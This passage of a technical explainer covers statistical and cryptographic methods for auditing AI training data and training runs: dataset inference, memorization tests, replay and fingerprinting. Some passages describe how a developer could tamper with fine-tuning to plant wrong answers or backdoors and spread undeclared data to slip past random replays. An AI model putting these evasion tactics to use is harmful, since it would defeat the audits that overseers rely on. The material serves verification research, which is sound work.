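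With a separate threshold for each source, the method found 52% of posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, but only 5.5% of scientific papers from the arXiv repository. Detection again rose sharply with repetition, from about 6% for papers inserted once to 14% for those inserted twice, 41% for four times and 79% for eight times. These figures are rough because there were only around 100 pairs at each of the higher repetition levels. After the model was later tuned to be a chat assistant, 89% of the average effect remained.

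### Pooling weak scores

Banaei and colleagues got much stronger evidence by testing a group of documents together. With 13 matched pairs, they had an 80% chance of detecting training at the 5% level. A simpler version of their test, in which a coin flip chooses one document from each pair, shows why so few pairs can be enough. If the model had trained on neither document in any pair, the chosen document would be equally likely to have the higher or lower score. The chance of it scoring higher in 10 or more of the 13 pairs would be 4.6%.

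Those figures depend on an almost perfect reference model. Banaei and colleagues needed 14 pairs when the reference was an independently shuffled run of the same training stage, but 87 when it was the public checkpoint from before that stage. Repeating the stage takes only about 1% as many tokens as the model's whole training, but for a much larger model this would no longer be cheap.

Dataset inference applies this approach to disputes over training data. In Maini and colleagues' example, a writer has published chapters that a developer may have used and private drafts that the developer can't have seen. The procedure is:

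1. Split both collections into two parts.
2. Using the first parts, calculate 52 membership scores for each text and fit a linear model that learns which scores help separate published chapters from drafts.
3. Apply that model to the second parts and test whether the average results differ in the direction that training would produce.

Maini and colleagues tried this on Pythia models and all 20 subsets of the Pile, the public collection those models were trained on. When they compared 1,000 training texts with 1,000 unseen texts, the P-value was below their threshold of 0.1 for every subset. Comparing two sets of unseen texts produced no false alarms. For more than half the subsets, about 100 texts were enough.

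Dataset inference needs two collections that differ only in whether the model trained on them. Drafts may not meet this condition, since writers revise before publishing. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports five comparisons in which the test wrongly identified unseen blog posts as training data.

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested dataset inference and two alternatives on 25 models. Only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. With suitable comparison texts from the Pile, dataset inference was right in 28 of 32 cases. All four errors were failures to detect training on general web pages, which make up most of a typical corpus. Dataset inference also produced false alarms when the comparison texts differed in style or content from the texts being tested.

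Differences in subject can be just as misleading. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers into a model's training data, other arXiv papers that the model had never trained on also became more probable, by about 4.3% per token. That is more than the extra effect of training on a particular paper. In over 99.9% of trials, a group of 13 unseen papers looked like training data when the comparison group came from Stack Exchange. Testing more papers doesn't help, because the difference in subject affects all of them.

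The error can also favor the developer. Huang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, fine-tuned a model on paraphrased doctor-patient conversations. A standard membership test wrongly identified synthetic conversations as training data because they were simpler and easier to predict. Huang and colleagues propose instead comparing the vocabulary and meaning of the model's output with those of the suspected data. This may reveal paraphrased sources, but its P-value still depends on a fair comparison with similar, independent data.

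### Synthetic comparisons and false discoveries

An auditor who lacks unseen texts can generate them. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* describes a method in which a small model writes new endings for passages from the suspected collection. The auditor then tests whether using membership scores as well as wording separates real endings from synthetic ones better than wording alone. In the trial on the Pile, Zarzecki and colleagues found this method correct in only 12 of 32 cases, while random guessing would be expected to get 16 right. They had only 2,000 documents per collection, too few to train a convincing generator.

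*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic comparisons to estimate how much of a collection a developer used for training. For one image generator, the average error was about six percentage points, and the analysis took 42.5 minutes on one A100 chip. An earlier method would have needed more than 1,500 chip-hours. Łapacz and colleagues tested their method only on image generators, and it gives no P-value.

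Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, aim to name individual training texts while controlling the share of wrong names. They score a set of texts known to be unseen, then calculate a P-value for each candidate:

*p* = (1 + number of unseen texts that look at least as familiar) / (1 + number of unseen texts)

With 999 unseen texts for comparison, a candidate that looks more familiar than all of them gets a P-value of 0.001. But if the auditor tested 10,000 unseen candidates at the 5% level, about 500 would be false alarms. Liu and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the *m* P-values and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest is at most *k*/*m* times the chosen error limit. The auditor then flags the *k* texts with the smallest P-values as training data. Liu and colleagues also adjust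 the P-values for the estimated share of training texts, which lets them flag more texts.

In one test with a 5% limit, an average of 4.94% of the items the method identified as training data were wrongly identified, compared with 13.11% for a competing method. However, the method identifies few items under strict limits. For a model with 20 billion parameters, it found at most about 6% of the training texts at a 10% limit, but 86% with one of the scores at a 50% limit.

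The guarantee holds only if the known unseen texts resemble the unseen candidates. Liu and colleagues suggest using news from after the training cutoff, but if the candidates are older, the two sets again differ in date. Their error limit controls only the average share of wrong entries on a list, so it is not a risk limit. The list is best used to choose records for closer review.

### Marker texts

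A publisher can avoid the comparison problem by making a random choice before anyone trains on its pages. Suppose it writes 1,000 similar marker sentences, publishes one at random on its website and keeps the other 999 private. If a model didn't train on the published sentence, that sentence is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. It then has a one in 1,000 chance of getting the highest score, so if it does score highest, 0.001 is a valid P-value. The publisher doesn't need to know how a model that hadn't trained on the marker would score the sentences, because the choice was random.

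The marker also has to leave a detectable trace. Banaei and colleagues' results suggest that several copies may be necessary, but deduplication could reduce them to one. Strings of random characters are distinctive, but a quality filter may discard them. In the same experiment, scores for random text also varied widely between training runs. Paraphrasing would remove a marker. Nobody can add markers to data that a developer has already collected.

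A developer could create similar evidence for its auditor by randomly holding back some documents from each source before training. Dataset inference would then have a fair comparison group. The auditor would need assurance that the developer kept those documents, and any copies of them, out of the training data.

### What a tokenizer reveals about its data

A tokenizer can provide evidence about the mix of sources in the text used to build it, without any queries to the model. Many developers build tokenizers with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes. A program counts adjacent pairs in the text, merges the most common pair into a new token, and repeats this thousands of times. The ordered list of merges records which pair was most common at each step.

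Suppose, with invented figures, that "th" makes up 3% of pairs in English and 0.5% in computer code, while a double space makes up 0.1% in English and 4% in code. If the first merge is the double space, it must have been more common than "th" in the mix, which is possible only if code supplied more than 45% of the pairs. Later merges add more limits, and a program can search for the mix that best fits them all.

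Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Data Mixture Inference*. They first recovered the proportions of known mixes, then applied the method to commercial tokenizers. They estimated that 39% of the data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, and that about 60% of the data for GPT-3.5's was code.

These estimates describe the data used to build the tokenizer, which may differ greatly from the model's training data. Some developers, for example, reuse another company's tokenizer. The auditor must also supply sample texts for each category, and unrepresentative samples can distort the result. A surprising mix is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't provide a P-value for the declared training mix.

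### Traces of the training order

Models gradually lose traces of earlier training texts as they train on later ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether a model came from a particular training run. The test is meant for developers who suspect that someone else is using their model, but an auditor could use it to check a declared training order.

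The auditor takes a random sample of training texts, gets the model's score for each and correlates the scores with the texts' positions in training. If the model has no connection with that training run, every shuffled order is equally likely, so the auditor can calculate an exact P-value. The auditor doesn't need unseen texts or a reference model, though a reference model can reduce the number of queries by a factor of ten.

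The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. At a correlation of 0.01, an auditor would need about 62,000 texts for an 80% chance of a P-value below 5%. At 64 tokens each, that is about 4 million tokens, which is tiny compared with the training corpus. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that others had adapted from Pythia and OLMo. The P-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases.

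They also found what appears to be a false provenance record. Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use, is documented as trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, but its scores matched the training order of the original version, with a P-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. This is the clearest example so far of a cheap check on a finished model exposing an error in the records.

The trace may be weaker in other runs. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, early and late documents left almost equally strong traces by the end. The model had forgotten more of the early documents, but they had also changed it more during training, because the adjustments shrank over the run. The P-value is also valid only if the developer shuffled the data at random and recorded the order before training. Anyone who wrote the order afterward could arrange the texts by score.

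### What the P-values rule out

Several cheap checks can give valid P-values, but each rules out a different possibility:

| Check | What a small P-value rules out | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| MinHash comparison | The two sets of files overlap by less than a stated share | The auditor picks the shuffles at random after both sides settle their files |
| Dataset inference | The model didn't train on any of the suspected collection | Chance decided which documents to hold back |
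| Marker texts | The model didn't train on the marker | The publisher chose the marker at random and kept the alternatives private |
| Training-order test | The model has no connection with the declared run | The developer shuffled at random and recorded the order before training |

The last three can help confirm that a developer used some of the data it declared, but they can't show that it used all of it or that it used no other data. Ballot polling, by contrast, tests the overall result directly.

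A failure to detect training also doesn't give the auditor a P-value for the claim that a developer avoided a collection. That P-value would be the probability of finding so little evidence if the developer had used the collection. Calculating it requires a guaranteed minimum strength for the trace that training leaves, which nobody has established. In one of Banaei and colleagues' exploratory comparisons, the model had trained on the source code of scientific papers, and testing it with text from the PDF versions reduced the measured effect by about two-thirds.

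## Costly checks: tracing single records and replaying parts of training

An auditor has to do slow work on a small sample to establish whether a license is real or whether a developer trained on data it never declared, because aggregate checks can't establish either. A reviewer can trace a sampled record to its source, and an engineer can replay a sampled stretch of training to see whether the declared files produce the declared weights.

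### Tracing a record to its source

The record for the gardening club's page on pruning roses gives a Creative Commons license. To check it, the reviewer first recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the fingerprint in the record, to confirm that they have the right text. They then open the crawler's log and the raw page and look for the license notice. Because the developer holds both, the reviewer also looks for an independent copy from March 2025, for example in a public web archive. Finally, the reviewer checks whether the club had the right to grant the license, since the notice in the footer doesn't cover an article that a member copied from a magazine.

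Other sources require different records. For a licensed news archive, the reviewer reads the contract, checks that it permits training and covers the right dates, and asks the supplier to confirm that it delivered the article. For a downloaded dataset, the reviewer traces the license from the hosting site to the dataset's makers, and then to the people who wrote the text. For synthetic text, the reviewer needs the logs of the model that generated it and records of the material used in the prompts.

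The auditor has to decide in advance which findings count as discrepancies. As in a ballot-level comparison, a finding matters only if it affects the claim. Suppose the claim is that under 2% of tokens lack a license:

| Record | What the reviewer finds | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed | The license is as recorded | 0 |
| Licensed | The collection date is wrong, but the license applied on both dates | 0 |
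| Licensed | The page was marked "all rights reserved" | 1 |
| Licensed | A quoted poem, 30% of the tokens, has no license | 0.3 |
| Licensed | No evidence of the license survives | 1 |
| Unlicensed | A valid license exists | −1 |

A wrong date would count as a full error if the claim were about collection dates. A license that forbids commercial use needs its own rule, since it may allow a university, but not a company, to train a model.

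The Data Provenance Initiative's audit of more than 1,800 datasets, mentioned earlier, traced whole datasets this way instead of single documents. According to the MIT Center for Constructive Communication, the datasets came from over 45 popular collections for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks. Even a tiny sample would reveal the error rates of more than 50% on hosting sites. If half of a source's license fields are wrong, five randomly drawn records will all be correct only about 3% of the time. A developer that copied its license fields from such a site should retrace them before asking for an audit.

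The Initiative also found that datasets closed to commercial use dominate some important categories, including less widely spoken languages, creative tasks and newer synthetic data. A developer that wrongly records one of these as open may therefore have trouble replacing it.

Tracing whole datasets can save an auditor work. If 40 of 299 sampled documents come from one dataset, the auditor has to trace that dataset's license only once. They still have to check that each document belongs to the dataset and that the license covers it, because the people who compile a dataset don't necessarily own the text.

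### Cost and disagreement between reviewers

No published figures seem to exist for how long it takes to trace a training record, or how often two reviewers of the same record disagree, so an auditor would have to measure both in a pilot. At an hour each, 299 records would take one person about seven and a half working weeks, but a single disputed contract could take days.

Disagreements between reviewers matter because they reveal mistakes. If each reviewer misses 20% of unlicensed documents, testing a 1% limit takes 373 clean reviews instead of 299, as calculated earlier. The auditor could instead have two people review every document and count it as unlicensed if either says so. If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss only 4% of unlicensed documents, and 311 documents would be enough. But reviewing each of those twice takes 622 reviews, so having one person review 373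 documents requires fewer reviews.

A second reviewer is more useful for measuring the miss rate. If the second reviewer finds ten unlicensed documents and the first had found eight of them, the first reviewer's catch rate is roughly 80%, though with only ten documents the true rate could easily be anywhere from 45% to 97%. A nearly clean sample may contain no unlicensed documents, so the auditor should mix in some known bad records without telling the reviewers. Even this won't measure every kind of mistake, because a skillfully forged contract may fool both reviewers into giving the same wrong answer.

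### Memorization tests on every segment

Choi and colleagues proposed checking a training run in two tiers. The auditor runs low-compute tests on every segment, then retrains any suspicious segments and a few random ones. For this, the developer gives the auditor a transcript of the run, which contains the data in the order it was used, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints.

The cheap tests rely on an effect that, as far as Choi and colleagues know, nobody had documented before. Just after a model trains on a document, it predicts that document unusually well, and the advantage then fades. They measure the effect with the model's loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts a text better. For a document *d* and a checkpoint with weights *W*, the memorization score is:

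*M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on unseen documents at *W*) − (loss on *d* at *W*)

Suppose that at one checkpoint the average loss on unseen documents is 3.20 and the loss on a particular document is 3.18. The document's score is the difference, 0.02. At the next checkpoint the losses are 3.19 and 3.01, so the score is 0.18. The increase of 0.16 suggests that the model trained on the document between those checkpoints.

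Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, slightly less than one full pass, and saved a checkpoint after each of 18 segments. On average, the score for each segment's documents was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. A random 1% of the documents was enough to show the pattern. The pattern also appeared in the Pythia models, and was clearer at a billion parameters than at 70 million. Near the end of training, when weight updates are small, it became hard to detect in the smallest model.

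The same scores give a rough upper limit on how much declared data the developer skipped. The auditor finds the range that contains the lowest 10% of jumps among unseen documents. Few of the documents the model trained on should fall in that range, but skipped documents behave like unseen ones, so about 10% of them should. If 4% of a segment's documents fall in the range, the estimated limit on the skipped share is 4% divided by 10%, or 40%. In the GPT-2 experiment, this calculation consistently distinguished honest segments from segments with only 5% of the data missing. It didn't give a useful limit for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model.

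These tests cost about 1.3% as much computing power as the original training. For each segment, the auditor calculates losses for four samples, each 1% of the segment's size:

- the segment's documents at the checkpoint before it
- the same documents at the checkpoint after it
- documents from the whole run
- unseen documents

Calculating a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text, so the total is four times 1% divided by three, or about 1.3% of the computation used for training, excluding any retraining. In the GPT-2 experiment, retraining one of the 18 segments would have added 5.6%.

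### Making the data determine its own order

A developer might try to construct a false transcript that really does lead to the final weights. It could start from "random" weights that are already close to the final ones. It could also arrange the data, or invent new data, so that each update moves the weights in a convenient direction. Choi and colleagues block both methods by deriving the random seed from the data:

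*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*dₐ*) ∘ *u*)

Here *H* is a hash function, *d*₁ to *dₐ* are the documents, and ∘ means joining the hashes end to end. The developer picks the number *u*, which lets it run several experiments on the same data. The seed *s* determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. The last documents in that order stay out of training and serve as the unseen documents.

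Changing even a single letter in one document changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the training data. A developer therefore can't steer the training by adjusting its data. An auditor who has the hashes can recalculate the seed and check that the developer used it.

The auditor must also test whether the checkpoints match this order. They take documents that the model supposedly trained on in a given segment and count how many have a larger jump in memorization than the median training document. If the order were unrelated to the real training, about half would. The probability of finding 60 or more out of 100 would then be 2.8%, which is the P-value for a count of 60. Choi and colleagues combine the counts from all checkpoints, so they need only a few documents from each.

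This defense requires the developer to have all the data before training begins. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, so the data doesn't exist beforehand and can't determine the seed. Choi and colleagues therefore exclude reinforcement learning. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning is increasingly important to the abilities of the most advanced models, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026).

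### Which false reports each tier catches

Choi and colleagues simulated several kinds of false transcript. Besides measuring memorization, they measured how far the weights moved between checkpoints, which takes almost no compute.

| What the developer does | Memorization tests | Movement of the weights | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the start of one run to the end of another | Traces of earlier segments stop at the join | Large jump at the join | Confirms the mismatch |
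| Invents checkpoints by averaging real ones | The expected traces are missing | No jump | Confirms the mismatch |
| Declares data that it skipped | Flag the segment | May look normal | Confirms the mismatch |
| Adds a lot of undeclared data to a few segments | Find nothing | Jump in those segments | Exposes it |
| Adds undeclared data to every segment | Find nothing | No segment stands out | Exposes it in a random segment |
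| Adds a little undeclared data to a few segments | Find nothing | Probably no clear jump | Will probably miss those segments |

The memorization tests miss undeclared data because the auditor can score only the documents they have. In the GPT-2 experiment, Choi and colleagues enlarged one segment by 50% with more web text, or by 5% with computer code. This made no difference to the memorization scores, but retraining the segment on the declared data revealed the additions, because the result was much further from the developer's checkpoint than two honest runs were from each other. In a similar test on the smallest Pythia model, retraining revealed an addition of about 3%.

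Even the 5% addition was fairly large. A segment contained about 490 million tokens, so 5% equals about 245 books of 100,000 tokens each. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, since both can involve very little text.

A developer could also hide the jump by skipping as much declared data as it secretly adds, so that the weights move a normal distance. The memorization tests may reveal the skipped data, so this works only if the developer skips very little. Temporarily using smaller adjustments than it reports would shrink the jump too, but Choi and colleagues haven't tested whether a developer could do that without harming the model.

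Retraining also requires suitable hardware. If the developer uses scarce or proprietary chips, the auditor may be unable to rerun even one segment. Choi and colleagues suggest asking the developer to retrain the chosen segment and save checkpoints more often. The auditor can then apply the same tests to the shorter segments and repeat the process until a segment is short enough to retrain independently.

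### Why honest replays don't match exactly

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of a calculation can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding 1.00 to that gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Different chips divide up large sums differently, and the small discrepancies this causes grow over thousands of updates.

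The auditor can either tolerate small differences or eliminate them. Choi and colleagues tolerate them. They divide the distance between the replayed and declared weights by the average distance that the two runs moved the weights during the segment. The segment passes if the result is below a chosen tolerance. Loosening the tolerance reduces false alarms but makes it easier for a developer to cheat undetected.

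Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, showed that a tolerance on weights can let tampering go undetected. In their scenario, a customer pays an untrusted company to fine-tune a model, and the company secretly nudges the model toward wrong answers on chosen examples while staying within the auditor's tolerance. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, the attack never worked when the auditor compared weights after every update. It worked 31% of the time with 400 updates between checkpoints and 100% with 2,000.

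Su and colleagues instead compare gradients, the lists of numbers that determine how training will adjust each weight. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Before the real training, replay a few honest intervals on many kinds of chip and record how much the gradients differ.
2. Set a limit for each of about two dozen percentiles of those differences, from the smallest to the largest, and multiply every limit by three for safety.
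3. After the company has committed to its checkpoints, choose some intervals at random and replay them.
4. Calculate the gradients at the replayed and declared weights, and reject the interval if any percentile of the differences exceeds its limit.

With this test, the attack failed at every interval length up to 2,000 updates. The method also caught four simpler kinds of cheating, including leaving out a tenth of each batch, in every replayed interval where they occurred. False alarms were rare. Even before Su and colleagues tripled the limits, at most 0.43% of honest replays failed in any test with fixed settings. With the tripled limits, the highest rate was 1.1%, which occurred when they reused limits from one dataset on another.

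Checking 5% of the intervals, with five auditors each replaying the sample, added 14.3% to the cost of training. The method is "optimistic" because the customer accepts the work unless a random check fails, in which case the company loses a deposit. Su and colleagues calculated the 14.3% figure for training that updated only about 25 million of the model's 4 billion parameters. Their limits are also empirical, so they provide good evidence about the attacks the team tried but don't guarantee a maximum chance of accepting a false segment.

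Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, found a faster way to check a single update by retraining only the model's last layers, which takes about a third as long as the update itself. They tested it on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, against attacks that poisoned at least 10% of a batch.

### Making replays exact

If the auditor can reproduce training exactly, the comparison needs no tolerance, and a difference of one bit exposes a false segment. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, achieved this across three types of Nvidia chip. The trainer calculates with more digits than the model needs and rounds after each step. Differences between chips are usually too small to change the rounded result. When a value is so close to a rounding boundary that another chip might round it the other way, the trainer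 logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

With this method, Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights for an image model with 23 million parameters and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Under their prototype, the trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The GPT-2 log took about 20 megabytes per update, whereas saving all the weights would take 2.78 gigabytes. The trainer logged millions of rounding decisions, but the auditor needed only about 20 to 25 per update.

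Exact replay also makes disputes easier to resolve. If the auditor's final weights differ from the trainer's, they can compare hashes from halfway through the run, then from halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. Twenty comparisons are enough to find the first false update among a million. But Srivastava and colleagues' auditor repeats the whole run, which takes too much compute for the largest models.

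Exact replay is easier if the auditor uses the same type of chip as the developer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that forcing a 7-billion-parameter model to train identically every time on eight H100 chips reduced its training speed by 1.6% to 8.2%. Exact replay is harder when developers split individual layers of a large model across several chips, because the available settings for exact results reduce the speed of communication between chips by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose software to avoid this slowdown.

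### A fingerprint for every update

Retraining a segment from its checkpoints costs a lot because each segment may contain thousands of updates. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, check single updates instead, while training is still going on. Their software runs alongside the training program and does the following:

1. Before each update, it records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the batch of text, and a hash of the optimizer's state. The optimizer is the part of the program that adjusts the weights, and its state usually includes running averages of earlier gradients.
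2. After the update, it records the new weights and state in the same way, and signs the entry. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry would break the chain.
3. It calculates a random number from the entry to decide whether to replay the update. Liu and Sharma set the chance at 1%.
4. For a replay, it reruns the declared update from the saved state and compares the results.

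The developer records the result before the random number is drawn, so it can't cheat on only the updates that won't be replayed. The replay also uses the developer's own chips, which avoids discrepancies between different types of hardware.

To make the fingerprint, the software multiplies each table of weights by a much narrower table of fixed random numbers and hashes the result. This is fast enough to do at every update. Liu and Sharma tried to change a 100-million-parameter model's behavior without changing its fingerprint, and the fingerprint exposed every change they reported. With the system running, training a model with 2.02 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

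In tests, Liu and Sharma almost always detected data that had been added, skipped or substituted in amounts comparable to known poisoning attacks. They had spread the changes evenly over the run, which makes detection much easier. A developer that falsifies one update has a 99% chance of escaping a replay. If it falsifies 299, its chance of escaping all replays is 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. This is the zero-error rule from the license example, with false updates in place of sampled records.

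The proved guarantee is much weaker for some kinds of cheating. Liu and Sharma prove that if a false update changes the optimizer's state, the chance of escaping detection *k* times is at most about 0.99ᵏ. But a developer might manage to change only the weights, without changing the fingerprint. Then the proof relies on comparing one randomly chosen weight in each replay. If the change affected 1,000 of 2 billion weights, the guaranteed chance of catching it would be about five in a billion per update.

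The system also depends on a signing program that runs on the developer's computers. Anyone who could forge its signatures could write a false chain. Liu and Sharma's proofs assume a cryptographically secure version of this program, but their practical version relies on disguising its code so that the developer can't understand or alter it. They asked an AI coding agent to break it, and after eight hours the agent had failed. They call this a minimal test and don't claim the program is fully secure. A large AI developer would have far more time and skill.

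If the chain is genuine, an auditor can use it to check all the training data for a particular passage, which a random sample doesn't allow. The auditor can do this because the chain contains a hash of every short sequence of tokens in the data. Finding no match would show that the passage didn't appear word for word in the recorded training run. The model could still have trained on a paraphrase, or have learned the passage before the recorded run began.

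### Mathematical proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. An auditor could check the proof without repeating the calculation or trusting a signing program. The obstacle is that such proofs take a long time to produce. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one update of a simplified image model with 10 million parameters, using 16 images. Their own replay method took six seconds.

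Later systems can handle larger models, but with restrictions. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe one that takes about 250 seconds to prove a single update of a 13-billion-parameter model during a form of fine-tuning that trains only small additions to the weights. Existing systems also prove a whole-number version of the calculation, which differs slightly from the one the chips performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proving an entire large run this way would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

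Under one proposed scheme, the developer proves only randomly chosen parts of the training run. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its data, starting weights and model design. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while the auditor's devices record the traffic between machines. The auditor then picks updates at random, and the developer has to prove that its declared procedure produced the recorded hashes and traffic.

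For a model with 405 billion parameters, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add about 2% to 10% to the developer's training costs, not counting the proofs themselves. They think a working prototype is possible in about three years, but nobody has built one, and they list thirteen unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and include many of the largest current models.

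### How many segments to replay

With segment replay, the auditor needs to know how likely a random selection is to include a false segment. Suppose a run has *m* segments, *k* of them are false, and the auditor replays *r*, chosen at random after the developer has fixed its records. The chance that the first chosen segment is honest is (*m* − *k*)/*m*. If it is, *m* − 1 segments remain, of which *m* − *k* − 1 are honest, so the chance for the second is (*m* − *k* − 1)/(*m* − 1). Multiplying *r* such fractions gives the chance of missing every false segment. This is the same as counting the selections that contain only honest segments and dividing by the number of all possible selections:

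P(catch at least one) = 1 − C(*m* − *k*, *r*) / C(*m*, *r*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from a set of *a*. Su and colleagues use a formula of the same form to calculate how often an honest company would fail an audit by chance.

In the GPT-2 experiment, with 18 segments, an auditor who replayed three at random would have a 17% chance of catching one false segment and a 44% chance of catching at least one of three. For a run with 1,000 segments, a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment takes:

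| False segments | Segments to replay | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 29 | 2.9% |
| 50 | 57 | 5.7% |
| 10 | 258 | 25.8% |
| 1 | 950 | 95% |

The formula also gives a P-value. If all 57 replayed segments match, the auditor can confirm, at a 5% risk limit, that fewer than 50 of the 1,000 segments are false. Only randomly chosen segments count toward the 57. Replaying a segment because its weights moved suspiciously far can expose a false report, but a match doesn't count. The result limits the number of false segments, not the number of undeclared tokens, because a false segment could contain more undeclared text than declared text.

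Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimates of $60 million to $120 million for training a model like Llama 3.1 405B. If training cost $100 million, replaying 57 segments would cost about $5.7 million, compared with $1.3 million for memorization tests on the whole run. The developer would also have to keep 1,000 checkpoints of about 810 gigabytes each, or 810 terabytes in total, plus the optimizer's state.

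The P-value is valid only if a replay always exposes a false segment. If it does so only half the time, the auditor needs about twice as many replays. Replays can also raise false alarms. If hardware noise makes 0.5% of honest segments fail, an honest developer has a 25% chance of at least one failure in 57 replays. Choi and colleagues suggest retraining a failed segment several more times to see whether the declared checkpoint is an outlier. The auditor should set the rule for these retests before starting the audit.

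A dishonest developer can choose how to spread its undeclared data. Suppose it wants to add the pirate library of 20 billion tokens to a run of 15 trillion, divided into 1,000 equal segments:

| Segments used | Extra data in each | Chance that 57 random replays include one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13% | 100% |
| 20 | 6.7% | 69% |
| 2 | 67% | 11% |

If the developer spreads the library over the whole run, every replay will include some of it, but an extra 0.13% is far less than the smallest addition Choi and colleagues tested, so an auditor would probably need exact replay to detect it. If the developer puts the whole library into two segments, even a crude replay of either would reveal it, but a random sample will probably miss both. The weights should move unusually far in those segments, though, as they did when Choi and colleagues enlarged a segment by 50%, and that would give the auditor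 a reason to retrain them anyway. The 20-segment version may be the hardest to catch, because each addition is close to the smallest that anyone has detected by comparing weights, and the random sample misses all 20 segments almost a third of the time.

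## Combining the checks: strata, sample sizes and when to stop

Suppose a developer has item-level records for most of its corpus but none for an old web crawl. Stratum A, the part with records, holds 90% of the tokens, and stratum B, the crawl, holds 10%. The developer claims that under 2% of all tokens are unlicensed, and the auditor sets a 5% risk limit. For simplicity, assume for now that the manifest is complete and reviewers make no mistakes.

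Every record in A shows a license, so the auditor draws tokens at random and checks the records of the documents that contain them. A record that wrongly shows a license is a violation. B has no records to compare, so the reviewer has to determine whether each sampled document is licensed, and an unlicensed one is a violation. This is a hybrid audit, with comparison in A and polling in B.

Polling is much less of a disadvantage here than in a close election, because nearly every item should be licensed and a clean draw from B is as informative as a clean draw from A. Draws from B take more work to review, since without a record the reviewer has to find out where a text came from before looking for its license.

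### Two clean samples

Let *a* and *b* be the unlicensed shares of the tokens in A and B. The claim is false if 0.9*a* + 0.1*b* is at least 0.02. If the claim is false and all the violations are in A, *a* is at least 2.22%, which 134 clean draws from A are enough to exclude under the zero-error rule. If they are all in B, *b* is at least 20%, and 14 clean draws from B are enough.

It is tempting to stop there, with samples of 134 and 14. But the violations could be in both strata. For any one split, the chance that both samples come out clean is

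(1 − *a*)^*n*A × (1 − *b*)^*n*B

where *n*A and *n*B are the numbers of draws. The first two columns below show how 2% of the corpus might divide between the strata.

| Unlicensed in A, % of corpus | Unlicensed in B, % of corpus | 134 draws from A all clean | 14 draws from B all clean | Both clean | Both clean, with 135 and 15 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0 | 0.049 | 1.00 | 0.0492 | 0.0481 |
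| 1.80 | 0.20 | 0.067 | 0.75 | 0.0503 | 0.0483 |
| 1.27 | 0.73 | 0.149 | 0.35 | 0.0515 | 0.0471 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.224 | 0.23 | 0.0512 | 0.0456 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.474 | 0.10 | 0.0487 | 0.0412 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.044 | 0.0440 | 0.0352 |

As in SUITE, the P-value for the whole audit is the largest over all splits. With 134 and 14 draws, it is 0.0515, so the audit fails even though it passes at both extreme splits. With 135 and 15 draws, it is 0.0483, so the auditor can confirm the claim.

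In fact, 134 and 15 draws are enough, with a P-value of 0.0493. No other split needs fewer than these 149 draws in total, because the violations might make up exactly 2% of each stratum. The chance of a clean audit would then be 0.98 to the power of the total number of draws, however the auditor divides them. A single random sample from the whole corpus also takes 149 draws, so stratifying saves no reviews here. It does let the auditor use a different method in each stratum, and start on A while somebody is still reconstructing the history of B.

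Moving away from proportional samples increases the total number of reviews. Samples of 137 from A and 14 from B also pass, at 0.0495, but dropping the fifteenth review in B adds three in A. This saves time only if a review in B takes more than three times as long as one in A.

### Why the auditor may multiply

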